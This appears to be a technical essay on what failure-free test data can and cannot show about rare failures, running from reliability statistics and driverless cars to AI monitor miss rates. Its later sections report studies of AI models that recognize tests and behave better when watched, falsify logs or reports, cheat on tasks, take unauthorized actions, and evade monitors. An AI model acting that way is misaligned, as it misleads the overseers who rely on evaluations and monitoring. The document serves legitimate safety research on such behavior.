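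Even with independent trials, the bound applies to a single attempt, and an agent in deployment may get many. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four milestones. Testers start the agent ten times just before each milestone, and it fails all 40 runs. Suppose the developers want 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the 40 failures support that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual milestones. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support it for only up to 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to pass any milestone in deployment than from the testers' prepared starting points. The 40 runs do not test this assumption.

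### Estimating how much is missing

The rule of three suits a condition that somebody has named in advance. Developers may also want to know how much of deployment consists of conditions that nobody has recorded or thought of. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts that Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s.

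Suppose the developers sort 1,000 transcripts into scenario types, such as "agent emails a customer list" or "agent disables a test". Add the next transcript, to make 1,001. Its type is new exactly when no other transcript in the 1,001 shares it. If all the transcripts are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the last one. The chance of a new type is therefore the expected share of the 1,001 transcripts whose type occurs only once. Writing *N*<sub>1</sub> for the number of types that occur once in the *n* recorded transcripts, the Good-Turing estimate is

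$$\widehat{P}(\text{unseen type})=\frac{N_1}{n}$$

If 40 types appear only once in 1,000 transcripts, about 4% of future cases belong to types that the developers have never seen. As with the long transcripts, the monitor could miss all of these cases, which would add about 4 percentage points to its overall miss rate. The developers needed deployment data to learn how common long transcripts were, but they can estimate the share of cases from unseen types using the existing record, as long as deployment produces transcripts in the same way.

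The 4% could be one common type or hundreds of rare ones. If a type named in advance doesn't appear in 1,000 transcripts, the upper bound on its probability is 0.3%. That bound doesn't hold for the most common unseen type, because when there are many types, some are likely to be missing by chance. At most 1/*p* types can have probability *p* or more, and adding up their chances of being absent gives a bound of about 0.8% that holds for all unseen types at once. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops intervals for the probability of the most common unseen type.

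The estimate depends heavily on how the developers define the types. If they treat every transcript with different wording as its own type, all 1,000 types occur once and the estimate is 100%, which is correct but uninformative. If the only types are "short" and "long" and both occur often, the estimate is zero, even if many future attacks are unfamiliar. A useful type is narrow enough that the monitor performs about equally well on all its members. The developers should also fix the definitions before counting, because splitting or merging a few types afterwards can change the estimate.

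Dependent cases can make the estimate far too low. Suppose 200 users each run a different scenario five times in a row, producing 1,000 transcripts. No scenario occurs exactly once, so the estimate is zero, even if almost every new user brings a new scenario. *Just Wing It* (2024) shows that for sequences that tend to repeat their last value, this error can persist however long the record grows, and develops an estimator that does converge. In this example, the developers could also count each user once. All 200 scenarios would then occur exactly once, and the estimated chance that the next user brings a new scenario would be 100%.

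### Failure-free miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock estimated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Under the rule of three, dividing three by that rate gives the required distance, 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12 and a half years to cover it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

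Ten years later, the mileage exists, but it came from commercial service. Waymo lists 220.6 million miles without a human driver in five cities through March 2026. By June it was adding more than 4 million a week, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). At that pace, the total would pass 275 million that summer. That would meet Kalra and Paddock's test only if there were no deaths, since one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

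Crashes that are more frequent than fatal ones have provided evidence sooner. Waymo reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 47 fewer, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 50. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analyzed about 50 million driverless miles and found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). These results make it likely that the cars also cause fewer deaths, assuming that whatever prevents ordinary crashes also prevents fatal ones.

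The evidence shrinks quickly when the record is divided by city. CleanTechnica reports that human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over Waymo's mileage in Atlanta, where Waymo had none. A driver only as safe as the average human would have a 30% chance of having no such crashes over that mileage.

The calculation also assumes that every mile tests the same system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that testing supports a reliability claim only if it used the same version of the software. By that standard, a company that updates its cars' software every few weeks never accumulates 275 million miles on any one version.

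### Very high reliability

Aircraft engineers faced a harder version of the problem decades earlier, because civil aviation required some systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a period of perfect operation implies about the future. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no opinion about it. After *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is then

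$$P(\text{no failure for another } t \text{ hours})=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. A 50% chance of lasting another billion hours requires a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails. Testers would wait more than a million years to see a single copy fail, or 114 years to see the first failure among 10,000 copies running at once.

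Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement still requires a long wait. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program whose failure rate fell with each repair. Reaching the aviation target would take 23 repairs, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the most frequent bugs first, so each further gain in reliability takes more testing than the one before.

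Engineers also can't show by calculation that a combination of imperfect programs meets the target unless they know how often the programs fail together. The same is true of two monitors run side by side. If each misses 1% of harmful transcripts and their misses are independent, both miss one harmful transcript in 10,000. But suppose all the misses come from the hardest tenth of these transcripts, where each monitor misses 10%. Even if the monitors are independent within that tenth, both miss one harmful transcript in 1,000 overall. Littlewood and Strigini point out that independently written programs fail together for this reason, since an input that makes one fail is probably difficult.

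These arguments set no universal limit on the reliability that testing can support. In their later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini object to readers who credited them with a fixed number, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on how many tests are feasible, and simulation has made large test runs practical. They add that as the number of tests grows, other doubts start to dominate, such as whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that grades the results is correct. A developer who runs a language-model monitor on ten million synthetic transcripts faces the same doubts about whether the transcripts are realistic and their labels correct.

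### What prior evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini's observer knew nothing about the system before the test, but engineers usually know something. Bayesian methods combine that knowledge with the test record. But they normally require a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify so much detail. When the record contains no failures, the unjustified probabilities can determine the answer.

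Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for much less. The assessor states only a confidence *θ* that the failure rate is below some ambitious target *ε*, and the method then assumes the least favorable set of beliefs that fits this statement. With no failures in *n* miles, that worst case puts the failure rate either at *ε* or just above the required limit *p*. The odds that the system meets the limit are therefore at least

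$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\,e^{(p-\varepsilon)n}$$

Let *p* be Kalra and Paddock's human fatality rate and *ε* a hundredth of it. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car's fatality rate is at most *ε* needs about 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. Starting from 50% confidence takes 273 million miles, and starting from 10% takes 476 million.

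Starting with prior confidence does reduce the miles needed, but it also supplies most of the final confidence. The 69 million miles raised it only from 90% to 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the starting figure on the design of simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, and on how often similar systems turned out to be sound. Without such a record, 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver is unfounded. For a coding agent's monitor, that record hardly exists yet.

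Related methods reuse old evidence after conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) assumes 90% confidence that a vehicle's new environment is no more dangerous than its old one. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new environment, adding 1,000 from the old one raises confidence in the safety claim from 84% to about 90%. More scenarios from the old environment would add little, because they can't remove the doubt about whether the new one is more dangerous.

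Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a vehicle's safety monitor whose log shows when the monitor erred but not whether the error was a miss or a false alarm. They find that assessments based on such a log can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use it conservatively.

Another response is to certify a system for a shorter period. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that regulators can approve a small fleet of aircraft for six months, then use that experience to approve a larger fleet for the next six, instead of certifying the aircraft type for its whole life at the start. Shorter periods are easier to certify because, under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failure has a 91% chance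 of surviving another tenth of that time. The public still bears the remaining 9% risk of failure, so this approach suits systems whose early failures would be tolerable.

### Extrapolating to rare model behaviors

A tester can send a language model the same prompt many times, or read the model's probabilities directly, and learn that a harmful answer has one chance in 10,000 even though it has never appeared. Aircraft software doesn't provide this kind of information. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of such an answer the prompt's elicitation probability and use it to forecast what a model will do over far more prompts than anyone has tested.

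Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, says that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape named after Emil Gumbel for the transformed score −log(−log *p*), where *p* is the elicitation probability. This implies a power law, with constants *C* and *k*:

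$$-\log Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k}$$

They estimate the constants from the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to larger numbers of prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10<sup>−8</sup>, and one in 1,000 has one above 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in prompts, so one prompt in 10,000 should exceed 1%, and one in 100,000 should exceed 10%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly not have produced the behavior.

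To check the forecasts, the team generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, and came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

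Even when it is off by a factor of 50, the forecast is more precise than the rule of three, which would show only that the rate of harmful answers is below 0.3%. The added precision comes from assuming that the tail keeps its shape beyond the data. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 triggers a hidden flaw in a model, and the flaw has no effect on other prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of missing the flaw, in which case the ten highest scores lie on the same line as they would without it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and only for deployments whose prompts came from the same source as the test prompts.

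Later methods measure rare behavior instead of extrapolating to it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes an unsafe version of a model, samples answers from it, and reweights them with the density ratio, so an answer that is 1,000 times rarer in the original model than in the unsafe one counts as a thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities near one in 10,000, whereas 500 samples from the original model would have a 5% chance of containing at least one harmful answer. Overlap matters here too, because the estimate leaves out any kind of harm that the original model can produce but the unsafe version never does.

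That method takes one prompt at a time. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often a random prompt causes extreme behavior, such as an answer that runs past 20,000 tokens. They reach the rare event in steps. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they sampled 1,000 prompts and kept the tenth with the longest answers, which ran past 878 tokens. They then generated variations of those prompts that also passed 878 tokens, and again kept the longest tenth. After three such steps, about a third of the prompts passed 20,000 tokens, which gives

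$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.335\approx0.0003$$

The whole procedure took 3,700 prompts. Plain random sampling with that many prompts would have found about one such answer. In four configurations where the team could check the estimates directly by random sampling, the two agreed on average, but the team has not validated estimates of much smaller probabilities.

The 0.0003 applies only to the experiment's artificial prompts, which a small language model helped generate from random numbers. Using a different small model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating any of them as a rate in real use. They contrast their approach with OpenAI's deployment simulation, which uses realistic conversations but is less precise when the behavior is rare.

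## When the system's own policy limits the data

Developers who record enough sessions will eventually see a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 sessions. But no number of sessions will show them a behavior that appears only in conditions the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, keeps the system from reaching. If the policy then changes, even a long record of earlier sessions may be no guide to what the system does next.

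### A feedback rule that hides an unstable system

Suppose a chemical reaction heats a tank like the earlier one, and a controller holds it near a target temperature. The equation is still *x*(*t* + 1) = *ax*(*t*) + *bu*(*t*), but *x* is now the number of degrees above the target. The controller always sets the dial to *u* = −0.3*x*. The engineers know this rule but not *a* or *b*. The tank starts 10 degrees above the target, and the engineers record 5 degrees above it after one minute, 2.5 after two, and so on.

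Substituting the rule into the equation gives *x*(*t* + 1) = (*a* − 0.3*b*)*x*(*t*), so the record determines only that *a* − 0.3*b* = 0.5. The pairs (*a*, *b*) = (0.8, 1) and (1.1, 2) both satisfy this and produce identical records. With the rule off and the dial at zero, a deviation of 10 degrees shrinks by 20% a minute in the first tank and grows by 10% a minute in the second. After 25 minutes it is 0.04 degrees in the first and 108 degrees in the second. The record is therefore informative for the claim that the tank is stable with the rule on, but not for the claim that it is stable with the rule off.

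Random disturbances would not help. They would keep the temperature and the dial moving, and the dial settings could even be persistently exciting. But every setting would still be −0.3 times the temperature, so the engineers would never see the same temperature with two different settings. (The fundamental lemma avoids this problem by assuming that there are no disturbances.)

The engineers can distinguish the tanks as soon as they set the dial differently from the rule. If they set it to −2 instead of −3 when the tank is 10 degrees too warm, the deviation falls to 6 degrees in the first tank and 7 in the second. Switching to *u* = −0.4*x* also works, because the deviation then shrinks each minute to 40% of its previous value in the first tank and 30% in the second. The engineers can also distinguish the tanks if they know *b* from the dial's design. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient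 in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) concludes from a similar example that what engineers can identify under feedback depends on their prior knowledge of the system and controller, and on which inputs they can vary.

A more complicated rule can be enough by itself. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019) generally advises using feedback of sufficiently high order, which roughly means feedback that uses enough past readings. If the controller used the temperature from one minute earlier, disturbances would produce many combinations of temperature and dial setting, so the engineers could estimate both *a* and *b*.

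Some methods use the knowledge that the controller stabilizes the system. *A Dual System-Level Parameterization for Identification from Closed-Loop Data* (2023) searches only among systems for which this is true. This can rule out absurd estimates, but it doesn't narrow the estimates for the tank, because the rule stabilizes every pair with *a* − 0.3*b* = 0.5.

Feedback can also produce a definite answer that is wrong. Suppose each unit of fuel warms a house by 10 degrees relative to the outdoor temperature, and a thermostat holds the house at exactly 20 degrees. The house burns one unit when it is 10 degrees outside and two units when it is 0. An analyst who has only the fuel bills and indoor temperatures would conclude that fuel has no effect on warmth, and more winters of data would only make the analyst more confident. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025)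 explains that standard estimates can stay wrong even with infinite data, because the disturbance (here the weather) affects both the input and the output.

### Bursting in adaptive control

The better an adaptive controller works, the less we can learn about the system from its data. Suppose the tank is the unstable one, with *a* = 1.1 and *b* = 2, and the controller sets the dial to −*kx*, choosing *k* from its latest estimates. The tank is stable for any *k* between 0.05 and 1.05. Once the temperature has settled at the target, the readings are mostly noise, so the estimates drift and *k* drifts with them. If *k* falls to 0.02, deviations grow by 6% a minute, or tenfold in 40 minutes. The swing in temperature provides good data again, so the estimates improve and the controller brings the tank back to its target. The drift can then start again.

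Engineers call these episodes bursting. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) attributes them to disturbances combined with a lack of persistent excitation, and says they can arise in any system that a controller identifies and controls at the same time.

An estimator can drift in the same way without controlling anything. *MHE under parametric uncertainty* (2023) simulates a system with two sensors. One measures the state, and the other measures the state multiplied by an unknown factor. While the input is small, both readings are mostly noise, and a standard method's estimate of the factor keeps drifting away from the true value. When the input returns, the readings become informative, but the method interprets them using its bad estimate of the factor, so its error in the state surges. The paper's remedy, pulling the estimate toward a fixed starting value,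 prevents the drift, but while the input is small, the estimate then reflects the engineers' initial guess more than the data.

### Dual control

The engineers could keep the data informative by making small random adjustments to the dial, but this would make temperature control worse. Suppose the tank is the stable one, with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 1, and disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees a minute. Under the rule alone, the temperature varies around its target with a standard deviation of 0.115 degrees. Random adjustments of typical size 0.1 raise that to 0.163, and after 100 minutes the engineers can estimate *b* with a standard error of 0.1. Adjustments a tenth as large barely affect the temperature, but reaching the same precision takes 10,000 minutes, or about a week.

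According to *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Feldbaum introduced the term dual control for this problem in 1960 and 1961. An ordinary adaptive controller uses only past observations, while a dual controller also accounts for the information its next actions will provide. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024) credits Feldbaum with observing that the best controllers for uncertain systems tend to both regulate and experiment. The best balance is usually too hard to compute exactly, so engineers have mostly developed approximations.

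In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer (2026) derives an exact solution for linear systems with one input, designed for the worst case over the disturbances and the unknown parameters. The controller adds a random term to its input until it has enough data, then stops experimenting and treats its estimates as correct. Rantzer assumes that how the system evolves on its own (the matrix *A*) is already known, and that the controller has to learn only the effect of the input (*B*), which it can do only by using the input.

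Adding as much random variation as possible is wasteful. *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) compared this strategy in simulation with a dual controller that targets the uncertainty most relevant to the task. The random strategy led to slightly better control afterwards, but the improvement was too small to make up for the exploration, and the dual controller had the lowest total cost.

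### The concentrability coefficient

Offline reinforcement learning faces the same limit without any chance to experiment. An algorithm receives a log of states, actions and rewards that one policy produced, and has to find a better policy from the log alone. Write *d<sup>μ</sup>*(*s*, *a*) for the share of the logged policy's visits in which the system is in state *s* and takes action *a*, and *d<sup>π</sup>*(*s*, *a*) for the same share under a new policy *π*. The concentrability coefficient is the largest density ratio between them:

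$$C^{\pi}=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\mu}(s,a)}$$

Suppose an agent's new policy changes a server's permissions in 10% of its visits, but this action makes up 0.1% of the log. The ratio of the two frequencies is 100. If the log never contains the action, the ratio is infinite.

The coefficient determines how much data an algorithm needs. Let *n* be the number of logged sessions, *H* the number of steps in each and *S* the number of states. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) shows that its algorithm finds a policy whose expected reward falls short of the best policy's by at most about

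$$\sqrt{\frac{H^3 S\,C^*}{n}}$$

where *C*\* is the coefficient of the best policy. Up to logarithmic factors, this matches a lower bound that applies to every algorithm. A ratio of 100 therefore calls for about 100 times as many sessions as a ratio of 1, which is the value when the logged policy was already the best one.

Differences between the policies multiply across steps here too, because actions determine which states come next. Suppose an agent reaches a company's production server only after making three particular choices in a row. The logged policy made each choice 10% of the time, and the new policy always makes it. The ratio for each choice is only 10, but the agent reached the server in one session in 1,000 under the logged policy and reaches it in every session under the new one.

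How much of this coverage an algorithm needs depends on its method. A pessimistic algorithm, which assumes that actions with little data are bad, can find a good policy with coverage of only the best policy, or of another good policy it is meant to match. It may miss a better policy that the log barely covers, but poor data won't cause it to choose a bad one. Other guarantees need a finite ratio for every policy, which *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes as a much stronger assumption because it requires a highly exploratory dataset. Coverage of all policies also makes the problem simpler. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) shows that offline learning then reduces efficiently to regression, which is predicting a number from examples.

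If the data don't cover even the best policy, no algorithm can succeed in general. *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) proves this with an example that has three actions. The log contains only the first action, which always had a reward of 0. In one possible world, the second action has a reward of 1 and the third has a reward of 0. In another, these rewards are swapped. Both worlds produce the same log, so an algorithm must choose each action with the same probability in both. It chooses at least one of the two unlogged actions with a probability of at most a half. In the world where that action has the reward of 1, the algorithm's expected reward is at most half of what is available, however long the log is.

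Either requirement can apply to a safety certificate. If developers want to replace a coding agent with a new version, their log has to cover what the new version will do. If they claim that a monitor will work for any agent the company later builds, the log has to cover every policy those agents might follow. Developers can also imitate the pessimistic algorithm by blocking actions that rarely appear in the log. This protects the claim but also blocks harmless new behavior.

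### Few examples of what the monitor must catch

A well-behaved agent produces few harmful transcripts for testing its monitor, just as the adaptive controller produces little informative data at its target temperature. To support a claim that the monitor misses at most 2% of harmful transcripts, developers need about 150 of them, even if the monitor catches them all. If the agent does something harmful in one session in 10,000, collecting that many takes about 1.5 million sessions. Making the agent ten times safer raises that to 15 million.

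METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published MALT, a dataset of agent transcripts that shows how lopsided such records are. It has 103 examples of agents trying to bypass or ignore a task's constraints without being prompted to, and 8,229 runs that METR presumed harmless. A monitor that caught all 103 could still have a true miss rate of almost 3%. METR also expects about 6% of the presumed-harmless labels to be wrong. That would be about 490 runs, nearly five times the number of unprompted examples, and if a monitor correctly flagged one of these mislabeled runs, the flag would look like a false alarm.

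METR prompted models to behave badly to get more examples of bad behavior. This added 1,505 runs with behavior such as direct sabotage and targeted refusals, which METR describes as more explicit than natural runs. A prompted model follows a different policy, so a monitor's miss rate on these runs applies to unprompted misconduct only if prompted and unprompted misconduct are about equally easy to detect.

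The monitor's own decisions can also bias the record. Suppose an agent produces 100 harmful sessions, the monitor flags 80, and people review only flagged sessions. The archive then contains 80 harmful sessions, all caught, so the miss rate appears to be zero instead of 20%. Intervention can also make the monitor's scores look useless. If the monitor stops every high-scoring session before it does damage, the incident log will contain only low-scoring sessions.

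One partial remedy is to look for harmful cases without using the monitor. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute used examples of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate a monitor's miss rate. The institute still treats the monitor's count of cheating attempts as a lower bound. The hand-found examples may also leave out cheating that is hard for both people and the monitor to spot.

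### How often models recognize tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, creates the same ambiguity as the feedback rule. One model might behave well everywhere, and another only when it believes it is being tested. If both recognize every test, their test records are identical, and more tests of the same kind cannot distinguish them. The condition that matters, in which a model believes its actions are real, lies outside the data's support.

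Such a belief can appear in a model's written reasoning, or researchers can look for signs of it in the model's internal activations. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya measured stated awareness in OpenAI's o3 throughout a training stage that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no alignment tests. They also counted metagaming, a broader category that covers any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario's story.

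Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview also covers unstated awareness of being tested, using a tool that translates activations into short English descriptions. Anthropic applied the tool to simulated audits, after removing scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring, and to real coding sessions inside the company. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports a stricter measure from the system card for the later Claude Mythos 5.2. This measure counts a transcript only if internal evidence links the model's belief that it is being tested to something it chose to do.

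| Model and setting | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3, alignment tests, start of the training stage | Stated awareness of an alignment test | 2% of samples |
| o3, alignment tests, end of the training stage | Stated awareness of an alignment test | 20.6% of samples |
| Mythos Preview, simulated audits | Stated or internal awareness | 7.6% of turns |
| Mythos Preview, internal coding work | Stated or internal awareness | about 0.3% of turns |
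| Mythos 5.2, simulated audits | Internal awareness linked to a choice | 43% of transcripts |
| ChatGPT, production traffic | Stated metagaming | about 0.03% of turns |

Rates for different models are not comparable across measures, since a long transcript can count as aware because of a single turn, but comparisons within one measure are more useful. On the measure that gave 43% for Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 scored 36%, Mythos 5.1 35% and Opus 5 32%. The gap between Mythos Preview's rates in audits and in coding work suggests that the model can often tell simulations from real work, although the coding sessions were also less dramatic. Anthropic cautions that false suspicions could be more common in high-stakes deployments.

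Models have become more likely to say they suspect a test, but the trend is uneven. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 stated such suspicions significantly more often than earlier models, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published that September, found that the model's rate was similar to that of its predecessors. Stated suspicion is also an incomplete measure of awareness, because in most of the cases that Anthropic detected in Mythos Preview, the model never mentioned a test.

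Open models can also distinguish evaluation from deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters and found an internal form of this distinction in all of them. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, studied six mostly smaller models and found that the smallest react to a prompt's format, while larger ones often reason about its content. Removing telltale formatting may therefore do little to keep large models from recognizing an evaluation. Cleaning the prompts while also suppressing the internal signal changed the models' behavior in about 71% of 200 cases, more than either step alone.

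### Whether awareness changes conduct

Researchers can separate the effect of a model's awareness of being tested from the effect of the test itself by changing what the model believes while keeping the task the same, much as the engineers moved the dial away from its rule. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described such an experiment in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Covert misbehavior increased when his team removed passages showing test awareness from a model's reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none. Neither change fully determined the model's behavior, and Hobbhahn noted that the model may still hold an unstated belief that it is being tested after the visible reasoning is removed.

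Anthropic suppressed the internal signals in an early version of Mythos Preview. Cooperation with human misuse rose the most. Deception rose slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Suppressing random signals as a control had smaller or no significant effects, so the increases probably came from the loss of awareness. Even so, the altered model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without any suppression. For this model, awareness seems to have made the audit results look somewhat better than they should have.

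In November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported a larger effect. peralice gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, then added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% with the added line, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. Developers who tested Fable 5.2 with such a line and deployed it without one could underestimate this kind of cheating by a factor of about five. The result comes from one artificial task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, after almost never cheating in most of the environments that peralice's group had built to tempt it.

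Models that are more aware of tests or oversight don't always behave better. In one of the tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya analyzed, o3 could falsify its answers to a safety board. It reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but its rate of misconduct ended close to where it began. In another, o3 learned that a high score would block its deployment. Between the end of that training stage and release, metagaming in this test rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In some transcripts of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's reviewers found that the model internally treated the situation as a test, did not mention this, and behaved well. In others, it apparently took the environment for a fake and still carried out an unauthorized action. Anthropic drew these cases mostly from transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged in an early version of the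 model, so they don't show how often either behavior occurs.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also analyzed a test in which o3 could falsify a log. Metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7% between the same two points. The researchers could not yet say whether the model had learned to act well for its own sake or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

A developer therefore can't correct a test result without knowing how awareness affects the particular behavior. cheema criticizes the Mythos 5.2 system card for giving little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. Ivanov quotes a passage from the system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, about Apollo Research's preliminary tests. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment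 without substantial further experiments.

In the worst case, a clean result provides no evidence about deployment if the model recognized the test, so only unrecognized tests count. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests but recognizes 90% of them, the other 100 support an upper limit of 3% on its rate of misconduct, instead of 0.3%. If it recognizes 7.6%, the limit hardly changes. But that average can hide large differences between scenarios. Mythos Preview showed especially high rates of unstated awareness of being tested when it faced being shut down, when it had great autonomy in a high-stakes situation, and when it came across dangerous or unethical information during a routine task. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in the model's alignment scores on those scenarios. But if awareness did change its conduct there, the tests would be least informative about some of the situations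 where misconduct could do the most harm.

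## Measuring a dataset's coverage

In most of the examples so far, somebody knew which condition the data lacked, such as sessions longer than 50,000 tokens. Developers with a large archive of transcripts usually have to find the gaps themselves. Engineers have several measures for finding them. Some need a list of attributes for every case, some need a neural network's internal values, and some need only the text.

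### Completeness and representativeness

Aviation engineers first define the operational domain as a list of variables and their ranges. In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks that data be complete, meaning they span the whole domain, and representative, meaning they follow the distribution expected in operation. A random sample of 1,000 deployment transcripts is roughly representative but may contain no example of a rare condition. A collection with one transcript for every condition is complete but not representative, because rare conditions appear in it as often as everyday ones.

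To measure completeness, engineers can divide each variable's range into bins and count how many combinations of bins contain data. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, do this for VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They use 100 bins for the difference in altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 60 for the time until the aircraft are closest, and 9 for the system's previous advice, for a total of 55,296,000 combinations.

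They then reduce this number in two steps. First, they ignore the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed, which leaves 192,000 combinations. Second, they remove encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically or are too far apart in altitude to come within 100 feet, the danger limit. If the other aircraft flies level, the pilot's own aircraft can change the altitude difference by at most 53 feet per second, so ten seconds before the closest approach, the difference must be no more than about 633 feet for the aircraft to come that close. This second step leaves 76,416 combinations.

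The team had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, which covered 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.6%. A low figure was expected because those simulations were not designed for completeness. The list of 74,415 missing combinations is more useful than the percentage because engineers can turn them into new test scenarios.

The first step of the reduction is harder to justify than the physical constraints. The team fixed the other aircraft's vertical speed because it flew level in all their simulations, but the original list of variables includes aircraft that climb and descend. Before the team applied the physical constraints, the data filled 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations. Even if each of those 6,455 had occurred with all nine kinds of previous advice, the data would fill only about 0.1% of the original 55 million combinations.

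A combination also counts as covered once it contains a single row, whether or not the system gave the right advice. Stefani and colleagues therefore describe completeness as necessary but not sufficient for safety. If a combination has only one row and the system's advice was correct, the failure rate there could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence.

To measure representativeness, engineers first need a target distribution for each variable, ideally from real operations. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compare the data with the target using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

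$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

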